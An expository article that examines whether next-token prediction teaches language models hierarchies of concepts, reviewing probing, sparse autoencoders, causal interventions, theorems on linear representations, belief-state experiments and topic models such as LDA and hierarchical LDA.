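# Does next-token prediction teach language models a hierarchy of concepts?

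## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers begin by training it on a single task, next-token prediction, in which the network receives the start of a text and has to give high probability to whatever comes next. Nobody tells it which topic a text belongs to, which word is the subject, or that owls are birds. According to a common account, the network learns these things anyway, because they helped produce the text and good prediction depends on them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that to become good at this task, a network must come to understand "the underlying reality" that produced the text.

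The account usually includes a second claim, about depth. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described each layer of a deep network as turning its input into a representation at "a higher, slightly more abstract level". Applied to language models, the claim is that early layers handle syntax, middle layers handle meaning, and late layers combine information across whole passages. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) describes this view as pervasive, but the evidence for it in modern models as limited.

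Testing the account takes some vocabulary. One short sentence will serve for most of it: *The barn owl caught a mouse.*

### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, which all come from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, while rarer words are split into several. If "owl" is split into "ow" and "l", the sentence has eight tokens, counting the full stop.

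*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models, and nearly all current models use it. A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in a small Llama model and 80 in a large one. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "caught" can reflect that an owl did the catching. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

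A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. After layer ℓ, the vector at one position is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attn(1) + mlp(1)] + … + [attn(ℓ) + mlp(ℓ)],

where h(0) is the embedding and each bracket holds what one layer added. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Traces of spelling in layer 60 do not show that layer 60 does any work on spelling.

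After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one vector per vocabulary token. Multiplying this matrix by the final residual-stream vector gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the position of "a" in the example, the model might spread its probability over "mouse", "vole", "cold" and thousands of other tokens. Elhage and colleagues show what the layers contribute by considering a transformer without any. Such a model uses only the current token, so it can at best learn how often one token follows another. Its predictions after "a" would be the same whether the subject of the sentence was an owl or a commuter.

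The next-token loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "mouse" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over a vast amount of text. The loss formula has no term for concepts, so learning them lowers the loss only if it improves the model's predictions.

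### Hidden variables and three meanings of "hierarchy"

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that helps determine which tokens appear. In the example, the latent variables include the topic (such as wildlife or illness), the grammatical role of the next word, and the kind of creature that did the catching. The tokens give evidence about these variables. The posterior is the probability of each value of a latent variable, given the text so far. After "The barn owl caught a", the posterior for the topic gives wildlife a high probability, whereas after "The commuter caught a", illness and trains become much more likely.

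People who say that a model learns a hierarchy of such variables may mean any of three things.

In a part-whole hierarchy, smaller units of text combine into larger ones. The pieces "ow" and "l" form the word "owl", which is part of the noun phrase "the barn owl". That phrase and "caught a mouse" form a sentence, which is part of a passage. Linguists draw this hierarchy as a tree, and researchers who want full control over the tree train models on text from artificial grammars.

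A category hierarchy orders concepts by generality through "is-a" relations. A barn owl is an owl, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. "Bird" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "owl", and "owl" is a hyponym (a more specific term) of "bird". This differs from composition, in which words combine into longer stretches of text. "Animal" is not a longer stretch of text than "owl", and a sentence about an owl need not include the word.

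Layer order is the order in which kinds of information appear from a network's first layer to its last. It is a property of the network, not of language. In an imaginary model, layer 2 might join "ow" to "l", layer 10 might represent the owl as the subject, and layer 20 might represent hunting as the topic of the passage.

The research literature uses "hierarchy" for all of these and more. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) concludes that models of computer code organise knowledge "hierarchically", based on evidence about the order of layers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study category chains, such as dolphin up to mammal, but also chains of places within larger places, such as Tokyo up to Japan and Asia. The place chains are neither category relations nor the make-up of a text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis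 (2025), in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, describe an order in time, in which models learn the most important patterns of next-word co-occurrence earliest in training. All of these are reasonable to study, but it is a mistake to treat a result about one as support for another.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The popular account combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

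The inference claim is that the training objective rewards inferring latent variables. For example, a model that can tell whether a text is about wildlife or illness will predict "mouse" and "cold" better, and so reach a lower loss. *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a 2026 conference paper, gives the idea a mathematical form in which, under certain assumptions about how text arises, the vectors that a model learns approximate the logarithms of the posterior probabilities of latent concepts. It would count against the claim if a predictor that used only surface patterns, such as counts of recent words, reached the same loss as one that inferred the latent variable, because the objective would then not reward the inference. Even where the objective does reward it, a particular training run may fail to find that solution, so the claim is little evidence of what any one model has learned.

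The structure claim is that the inferred variables are hierarchically related inside the model. It needs separate evidence because a model could store "owl", "bird" and "animal" as three unconnected entries. If an experimenter edited a model's internal vector to change the owl into a trout, and all the information about birds stayed in place, that would count against a category hierarchy. Continuing "The owls near the barn" with "is" would count against a part-whole hierarchy, because the verb would agree with the nearest noun rather than with the whole phrase. Early evidence from artificial grammars is favourable. *Physics of Language Models* reports that a linear readout can recover the parse tree from a model's internal vectors.

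The layer claim holds that successive layers contain successively higher levels. It fails if a high-level property becomes readable before the lower-level ones that supposedly make it up, or if the level rises and then falls again. There is already evidence of the second pattern. In an 80-layer Llama model, Bogdan found that information about relations between two items peaked around layers 12 to 16, dropped, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* found syntax most readable in the earliest layers, less so in the middle, and more so again near the output. Cheng (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, finds that models build higher-order linguistic features in the middle layers. Abstraction might stop short of the top because the last layers have to produce one particular next token. A steady ascent through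 the whole stack is therefore doubtful, but an ascent could still occur in the first part of the stack. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* reports a progression from local patterns to compact summaries in models trained on artificial grammars.

Any of the claims can be true without the others. A topic model, a statistical method that infers the themes of documents from their word counts, recovers latent variables without any layers, and its themes may form a flat list. A network could store a complete, nested taxonomy of animals in a single layer. Another network could represent local information in its early layers and global information in its later ones without containing any "is-a" relations.

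### Reading a property from a vector

A probe, the simplest tool for looking inside a model, is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from the model's internal vectors. To test whether those vectors encode that owls are animals, researchers collect the vectors at thousands of nouns, label each noun "animal" or "not animal", and fit a classifier. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while an MLP probe has an extra layer and can detect more complicated patterns. If the probe does well on examples outside its training data, the property is decodable from the vectors. Probes can also target relations. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to recover a node's depth in a tree and the distance between two nodes.

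However, a probe with enough capacity can also reach high accuracy by memorising which words are animals, because the vector at "owl" identifies the word "owl". The knowledge is then in the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a measure of this risk called selectivity. The paper tested probes on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer, with the task of assigning each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed fixed, so "owl" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

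| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the random tags show that the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers bears directly on the layer claim. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises. Ranking layers by probe accuracy alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

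Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random labels, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The control also has to match the shortcut being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control assigned random labels to positions instead of words.

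A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the items features. The training loss has two parts,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction, and z the list of feature strengths. The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large total strength, which pushes most features to zero. The vector at "owl" might come out as a bird feature plus a feature for grammatical subjects. Those names come afterwards, from a person or another model looking at the texts in which each feature is active. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list several known faults. One matters a good deal for hierarchies: a specific feature can absorb a general one, so that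 the "bird" feature stays silent on owls because the "owl" feature already covers them.

### From encoded to used

Even a selective probe shows only that a property is encoded, not that the model uses it. The fact that "owl" has three letters can be recovered from the vector at that word, but perhaps no later layer uses it. Information may also be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. To show that the model uses the property, an experimenter has to change the vector and observe the effect on the output.

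Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another input. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "The barn owl caught a" and "The grey heron caught a". They then rerun the owl sentence, replacing the vector at the end of "owl" with the one from the same layer at the end of "heron", and let the remaining layers finish. If probability moves from "mouse" to "fish", the copied vector contained information that the later layers use. Repeating this at each layer shows where the information affects the prediction. But a whole vector contains many things at once, so the swap alone does not show whether the category, the species or some other difference changed the prediction.

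Ablation removes something instead of swapping it. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero or to its average, or subtracts from a vector the direction that a probe reads. If predictions get worse, the model needed what was removed. Dawes and colleagues used ablation to back up their probes, showing that removing the directions that encoded the tree damaged performance on artificial tree-traversal tasks. A null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer. Ablation can also remove unrelated information along with the target, so predictions may get worse even if the model didn't need the target.

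Sakata and colleagues tested whether a linear method could read a concept's parent from its vector, for instance that a dolphin is a cetacean. They then pushed the vector towards a different parent and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match. For organisms in Llama 3.2 3B, the readout was right 90% of the time and the push worked 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the readout was right 80% of the time, but the push worked only 12% of the time. The readout accuracy alone would not have shown that the directions revealing the parent have so little effect on the model's predictions. Qwen3 14B may well use the relation in some form that the method missed.

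## Why predicting the next token rewards inferring hidden variables

The inference claim rests on a piece of ordinary probability. Suppose a text depends on a latent variable z, such as its subject. The best possible prediction works out what would come next under each value of z, then weights each answer by how probable that value is, given the text so far:

p(next | context) = Σ_z p(next | z, context) × p(z | context).

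The last factor is the posterior. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any variable z, even one unrelated to the text. The posterior matters for training only when different values of z lead to different next tokens. A predictor with a poor posterior then gives the wrong weights to the predictions for each value of z, which raises its average loss.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical collection, half the texts are about wildlife and half are about illness. One word near the start of each text hints at its subject. That word is "nest" with probability 0.009 in a wildlife text and 0.001 in an illness text, and "fever" with probability 0.001 in a wildlife text and 0.009 in an illness text. Later the text reaches "caught a", which only three words can follow. For simplicity, their probabilities depend only on the subject.

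| Next word | If wildlife | If illness | Best prediction without the clue | Best prediction after "nest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| glimpse | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without a clue, each subject has a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the posterior after "nest":

p(wildlife | nest) = (0.5 × 0.009) / (0.5 × 0.009 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.9.

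The new probability of "mouse" is therefore 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55. If "mouse" comes next, the loss falls by 0.45 nats, from 1.05 to 0.60 (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If "cold" comes next, the loss rises by 0.85 nats. After "nest", "mouse" follows 55% of the time and "cold" 15%, so the loss falls by an average of 0.55 × 0.45 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.12 nats. The loss on "glimpse" doesn't change, because "glimpse" is equally likely under both subjects.

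A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the posterior to 0.99 and the average saving to 0.19 nats, so it adds less than the first. The order of the clues doesn't matter here, as in a topic model, though it often does in real text. The loss also rewards the right degree of confidence. A predictor that treated "nest" as proof of wildlife would give "mouse" a probability of 0.60 and "cold" 0.10, and its average loss would be 0.013 nats higher than that of the correct mixture. Training may take a long time to remove errors this small.

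In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) proves the general version. If a model assigns the same internal vector to several contexts whose best predictions differ, any unembedding will produce the same prediction for all of them. At best, the extra loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between each context's best prediction and the blend of those predictions. A model with a single vector for "nest" texts and "fever" texts could do no better than give "mouse" a probability of 0.35, adding the 0.12 nats of loss calculated above.

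The same theory limits the reward to features of the past that change the next-token probabilities. A model can discard any other feature without increasing its loss. If owls and kestrels were equally likely to catch mice, telling them apart would not reduce the loss at "caught a".

A model can reach the same loss without representing the subject, by using a rule that links "nest" directly to a 0.55 probability of "mouse". Representing the subject as a latent variable becomes worthwhile when there are many clues, because it reduces the network size and training data needed to reach that loss. If 1,000 clue words all affect the same 1,000 later words, direct rules need a million links, whereas linking each word to the subject takes about 2,000. Once the model learns to link a new clue to the subject, its predictions of all the later words can improve at once.

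### Why a concept might become a direction

The mixture formula describes what a good predictor computes, but not how its vectors represent the result. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in vector space. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two explanations, both for a simplified model of text in which every concept is a yes-or-no variable. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. Each combination of concepts has its own token, so the concepts can be inferred from the token. Real tokens can be ambiguous, since "bat" may mean an animal or a piece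 of sports equipment.

The first explanation needs only the softmax. Let f(x) be the final residual-stream vector for context x, and g(y) the unembedding vector for token y. Then

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose the odds of male to female are the same for rulers as for everyone else in every context that leaves gender open. Then the king–queen and man–woman differences have the same inner product with each of those context vectors, so the two differences are equal within the space those vectors span. The supposition holds when concepts are statistically independent, but that is a strong assumption for real text, where gender is correlated with occupation and many other things.

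The second explanation drops that requirement and is based on training. When a context settles gender as female, "king" should get a probability of zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the difference vectors. The difference vectors of all pairs that differ only in gender have to separate the same contexts, and Jiang and colleagues prove that these vectors gradually turn towards a single direction. The proof covers only a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations that included the rest, with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for a concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In Llama 2, context vectors and unembedding vectors for the same concept were much less aligned, though more aligned than those for mismatched concepts.

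In the simulations, the directions for different concepts came out nearly perpendicular whether or not the concepts depended on each other in the data. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore poor evidence about how concepts are related, including whether they form a hierarchy. The loss cannot have determined those angles, because, as Hong shows, multiplying every final vector by an invertible matrix and the unembedding by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged.

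### Vectors as mixtures of log-posteriors

*I Predict Therefore I Am* makes a more specific claim about what the final vectors contain. Its concepts can take more than two values and depend on each other in any way. The theorem says that, under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A · [ln p(c₁ | x), ln p(c₂ | x), …] + b.

Each cᵢ is one setting of all the concepts, such as "wildlife, past tense, plural". The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context, so the final vector is a linear mixture of log-posteriors.

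The proof compares two expressions for the same prediction. The softmax gives ln p(y | x) = f(x) · g(y) − ln Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule gives, for every setting c,

ln p(y | x) = ln p(c | x) + ln p(y | c) − ln p(c | x, y).

We then average the second expression over c, with weights p(c | y), and set it equal to the first. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token removes Z(x) and leaves one linear equation for f(x). Repeating this for enough tokens lets us solve for the whole vector. The first term on the right then gives the log-posteriors, and the second gives b. The third is an error term, and most of the assumptions exist to make it small.

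| Assumption | What it means | Is it plausible for text? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete concepts | Each concept has a finite number of values | Yes for tense or language; a simplification for sentiment or size |
| Concepts carry everything | Given the concepts, earlier words say nothing more about the next token | Only if "concepts" include grammar, exact names and anything the text might repeat |
| Optimal fit | The model's probabilities equal the true ones | Never exactly |
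| Diversity | Differences between unembedding vectors span the whole vector space | Yes: vocabularies have far more tokens than the vectors have entries |
| Approximate invertibility | Context and next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts (the doubt, ε, is near 0) | Doubtful for short or ambiguous texts, and for unstated intentions |
| Small total variation | Different tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same posterior over concepts | Doubtful for informative words: in the example, "mouse" alone makes wildlife 86% probable, and "cold" 14% |
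| Coverage | In a given context, swapping one of these tokens for another barely changes any log-posterior | Doubtful for the same reason: after "nest", swapping "mouse" for "cold" makes illness 22 times as probable |

The last two conditions apply only to the tokens used in the proof, so one could try to choose uninformative ones. But A is calculated from the differences between the posteriors those tokens imply, so tokens that keep the error small also shrink the signal. The proof shows that the error term shrinks, but does not compare it with the signal, which leaves a gap in the argument.

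An appendix to *I Predict Therefore I Am* tries to check the theorem's conditions on real models. The theorem needs ε to be near 0, but the appendix's stand-in for ε was 0.75 even at the fifth percentile, the most favourable end of the data. The paper still treats the check as favourable, because the error bound multiplies the total variation by |ln ε|, and the product was small. But |ln ε| was small (0.29) because ε was so far from 0. The stand-in is also crude because it combines the outputs of 27 probes into one probability distribution. This treats the concepts as mutually exclusive, although a word can be both plural and French.

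The main test on trained models used 27 two-way contrasts, including singular versus plural and English versus French, in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. If the theorem holds, the difference vector for a contrast should line up with a linear classifier for that contrast and not with the other 26 classifiers. The results roughly matched this prediction, even when the difference vectors and classifiers came from separate halves of the data. This is good evidence that these contrasts are linearly encoded, but weaker evidence that the vectors encode log-posteriors in particular, because a classifier that separates two groups of vectors will often point roughly from one group's average to the other's, whatever the vectors mean.

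The number of joint settings also grows very quickly, and 30 yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a version in which the vector mixes the log-posteriors of individual concepts, so the same 30 concepts need only 60 entries. Their proof requires the stronger assumption that the context alone leaves almost no doubt about any concept. That assumption fits poorly with an account of inference under uncertainty. For example, "The barn owl caught a" may make the subject of the text clear while leaving the kind of prey uncertain.

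They use this theorem to derive ConCA, a method for extracting concepts without labels. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature is supposed to be a log-probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, so a sparsity penalty that pushed features to 0 would mark concepts as present. ConCA therefore applies the penalty to an approximate exponential of each feature, which behaves more like a probability.

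Liu and colleagues tested ConCA on small Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models. For the same 27 contrasts, they compared ConCA's features with log-posteriors estimated by supervised classifiers. The best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. They also used the features to train classifiers on 4 to 128 examples from each of 113 datasets. ConCA often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight further datasets, where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, ConCA did better in nearly all settings. ConCA may well be the more useful tool, but the correlations measure agreement between two estimates of a posterior, and the true posterior is unknown for natural text.

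### Experiments in which the true posterior is known

Researchers can calculate the true posterior if they build the text generator themselves. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. Such a generator moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer would keep a belief state, meaning a posterior over the hidden states, and update it after every token x:

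η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**).

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a generator in state i emits x and moves to state j. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as the "nest" calculation, except that the hidden variable can change as the text goes on.

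One of the generators, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief about them is a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer could reach form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear regression from the transformer's 64-entry final vectors closely reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

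A second generator emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit is random whatever the first was, so the best next-token prediction after the first bit is the same whether that bit was 0 or 1, even though it affects the third. By Hong's argument, a model could drop the difference at this position, and a transformer can use attention to look back at the first bit later. The trained transformer kept such differences. Distances between its representations of the beliefs tracked distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they tracked distances between next-token predictions (0.31). But the regression recovered the full set of beliefs only from the vectors of all layers joined together, not from any single layer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer finishes one level of a hierarchy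 and passes it to the next layer.

These generators had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal vectors along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. The active direction changed about once every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. The documents read as fairly normal prose, but the active direction was a hidden variable with a known history. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone.

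A linear readout from the new model explained about half of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs (R² of 0.49). It picked the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The ideal observer, which had the advantage of knowing the writing model's exact probabilities, scored 76.2%. Jerpelea estimates that the hidden variable supplied only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, so even a variable that weakly influences word choice can be read from the model.

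A comparison model was trained on text that used the same eight directions, but in which the direction could jump to any of the others instead of only to a neighbour. Its readout still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the original model's score therefore came from recognising the current direction in recent words, and only about 0.08 came from having learned how the variable moves.

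Jerpelea also examined how the eight values were arranged in the model, as distinct from the model's estimate of which one is active. Their average vectors contained a ring in the correct order, although the directions were unrelated in meaning. An orderly arrangement of concepts inside a model may therefore reflect only which concepts tend to follow which in the text.

Real text depends on many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five three-state processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens, whose labels did not reveal the five parts. A posterior over every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate posteriors need only 10. The trained transformers used about 10, even when they had room for all 242. In another experiment the processes were not quite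 independent, so keeping the posteriors separate lost some accuracy. The models still adopted the separate form early in training and added dimensions later. The loss alone does not explain why the separate form came first, because the full posterior gives a lower loss.

This may be a poor guide to category hierarchies. Separate posteriors for each variable lose no information when the variables are independent given the tokens, but the levels of a category hierarchy depend strongly on each other. For example, an owl is always a bird.

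### What the objective leaves open

None of these results singles out the concepts people use. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same token statistics, and no amount of training text is enough to distinguish them. At best, a model recovers the distinctions needed for prediction. A category of owls, cats and mousetraps might be more useful for predicting the word after "caught a" than the category of birds. *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls its latent variables human-interpretable, but its proof doesn't depend on that.

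Good predictions do not guarantee a particular internal format. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly, although its vectors do not represent the beliefs linearly. Because the task can be solved without linear geometry, finding that geometry in their own models is evidence of what training tends to produce.

The assumption of an optimal model also matters. If two models have exactly the same output probabilities, and the diversity condition holds, their final vectors are linear transformations of each other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this need not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They construct pairs of models that group their inputs in the same way but arrange the groups differently in space. As the unembedding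 vectors get longer, both models assign almost all the probability to the same answers and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero, but their internal arrangements stay as different as before.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar problem in trained image classifiers, some of which had dissimilar representations despite being about equally accurate. The construction relies on near-certain predictions, but a language model often has to spread its probability over many tokens, so the problem may be milder in language models. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks also learned more similar representations. Even so, a low loss does not guarantee that a theorem about the lowest possible loss applies.

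*I Predict Therefore I Am* allows any pattern of dependence between concepts, including a tree, and concludes in every case that the final vector is a linear mixture of log-posteriors. This holds for "owl", "bird" and "animal" as well as for "French", "plural" and "polite". To predict levels inside a model, a theory has to assume that a tree of hidden variables generates the text.

The theorem also covers only the last layer. *I Predict Therefore I Am* lists this among its limitations and notes that earlier studies often found linear concepts in intermediate layers, where they sometimes faded before the output. If a network with one layer and a network with 80 both made optimal predictions, the theorem would describe their final vectors the same way.

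## Topic models and where the comparison with language models fails

Statisticians extended the topic model into a tree of hidden variables for text years before the first large language models. Topic models are one of the simplest cases in which predicting words rewards inferring something hidden, and researchers have since used them to explain what language models learn. The comparison gives some support to the inference claim but none to the layer claim. It can seem to support both because people draw topic trees and neural networks as stacks of levels.

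### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan set out in a 2003 paper. It describes how an imaginary author might generate a collection of documents. A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A wildlife topic would give high probabilities to "owl" and "nest", and an illness topic to "fever" and "cough". The imaginary author works as follows:

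1. For each of K topics, draw a word distribution β_k from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1.
2. For each document, draw a topic mixture θ from another Dirichlet distribution. One document might be 70% wildlife and 30% illness.
3. For each word in the document, draw a topic from θ, then draw the word from that topic's distribution.

The second Dirichlet distribution has a parameter, α, that controls how evenly documents mix topics. When α is small, most documents concentrate on a few topics.

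Summing over the possible topics gives the probability of a word w in a document:

p(w | θ) = Σ_k θ_k β_k(w).

If "nest" has a probability of 0.009 in the wildlife topic and 0.001 in the illness topic, its probability in the 70:30 document is 0.7 × 0.009 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0066. This probability is the same at every position in the document, because the topic model draws each word independently of the words already drawn.

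Analysts observe only the words, and estimate the topics and mixtures that would have made those words likely. The topics come without names, so "wildlife" is a label that a person gives to a list of probable words. A word can be probable in several topics, as "bank" is in both finance and waterways.

### A tree of topics

LDA's topics form a flat list. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) arranges topics in a tree, with one at each node. In this model, called hierarchical LDA, each document follows a single path down from the root, and each word comes from one of the topics on that path.

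In the title's metaphor, documents are customers, nodes are restaurants, and branches are tables. Customers tend to join popular tables, and each table leads to another restaurant, where they choose again. Suppose that n − 1 documents have already passed through a node, and that n_i of them took branch i. The next document takes branch i with probability n_i / (γ + n − 1) and starts a new branch with probability γ / (γ + n − 1). With γ = 1, if two documents took one branch and a third took another, the fourth takes the first branch with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and a new one with probability 1/4.

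The full recipe is:

1. Draw a topic for every node of the tree.
2. For each document, choose a path by applying the branching rule at each node.
3. For each document, draw the share of words that will come from each level of its path.
4. For each word, draw a level from those shares, then draw the word from the topic at that level.

Blei and colleagues fitted the model to 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, and obtained 25 topics on three levels. The root topic contained words such as "the" and "of". The middle level separated fields such as databases, algorithms and networking, and the bottom level divided them further. In one abstract about network flow, the procedure assigned "the" to the root, "algorithm" to the middle level and "vertex" to the bottom.

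General words collect at the top because every path includes the root, whose topic therefore has to suit all the documents. A node further down has to suit only the documents whose paths pass through it. "General" here means widely used, which is looser than the "is-a" relation of a category hierarchy. For example, "the" is more widely used than "algorithm" but is not a hypernym of it. Blei and colleagues also stress that a node contains the vocabulary its children's documents share, rather than a summary of the children, and its most probable words differ from theirs.

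Hierarchical LDA predicted words in held-out abstracts better than flat LDA with a similar number of topics (around 140), so its tree does capture something about real text. Blei and colleagues expected flat LDA to predict better if it had many more topics, because it lets a document combine any topics.

### Exchangeable words and a hidden mixture

In LDA, shuffling a document's words leaves its probability unchanged. Sequences with this property are exchangeable, and a theorem named after the statistician Bruno de Finetti describes all of them. If a sequence can continue indefinitely and remain exchangeable, its probability has the form

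p(x₁, …, x_n) = ∫ p(θ) p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(x_n | θ) dθ.

The sequence therefore behaves as if someone drew a hidden θ once, then drew every item independently from the distribution that θ specifies.

The link to next-token prediction takes one more step. Dividing the formula for n + 1 words by the probability of the first n, and applying Bayes' rule, gives

p(x_{n+1} | x₁, …, x_n) = ∫ p(x_{n+1} | θ) p(θ | x₁, …, x_n) dθ.

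This is the mixture formula from the previous section, with an integral in place of the sum. The theorem also guarantees that a suitable hidden variable exists. Once θ is known, the earlier words don't help predict the next one. A perfect predictor of exchangeable words must therefore make the same predictions as an observer who infers θ.

The theorem does not guarantee that θ consists of topics. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) gives the precise statement, in which θ is the distribution that the observed frequencies approach as the sequence grows. For a document, that would be its long-run word frequencies. LDA further assumes that these frequencies are a mixture of K topics. The same paper points out that the theorem applies to a transformer's output only if the model is exchangeable, meaning that it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability.

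### Looking for topics inside transformers

Three studies from 2023 tested the comparison on real networks. The models were small by current standards, and the results are best treated as preliminary.

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, began with artificial text that met the theorem's conditions. They used an LDA model with five topics and a 1,000-word vocabulary to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each, and trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next word. They then used a linear probe to predict each document's topic mixture from the transformer's final vectors. For documents with α = 0.5, the probe identified the largest topic 82.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for an LDA model fitted to the same kind of data. For more evenly mixed documents (α = 1), the figures were 70.5% and 79.6%.

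The researchers also trained word vectors together with a probe, without a language model, and this combination beat the transformer in both cases, scoring 85.8% and 79.4%. That is unsurprising for LDA text, in which word counts contain all the evidence about the topic mixture, but it means that high probe accuracy could come from recognising individual words.

To check this, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues trained five transformers, each on text from a different topic model, then tested every transformer on every dataset with a new probe each time. If the vectors had only identified words, the probes should have worked about equally well on every dataset. But they worked well only when the transformer had been trained on text from the same topic model. Training had evidently organised the vectors around the topics in the training text.

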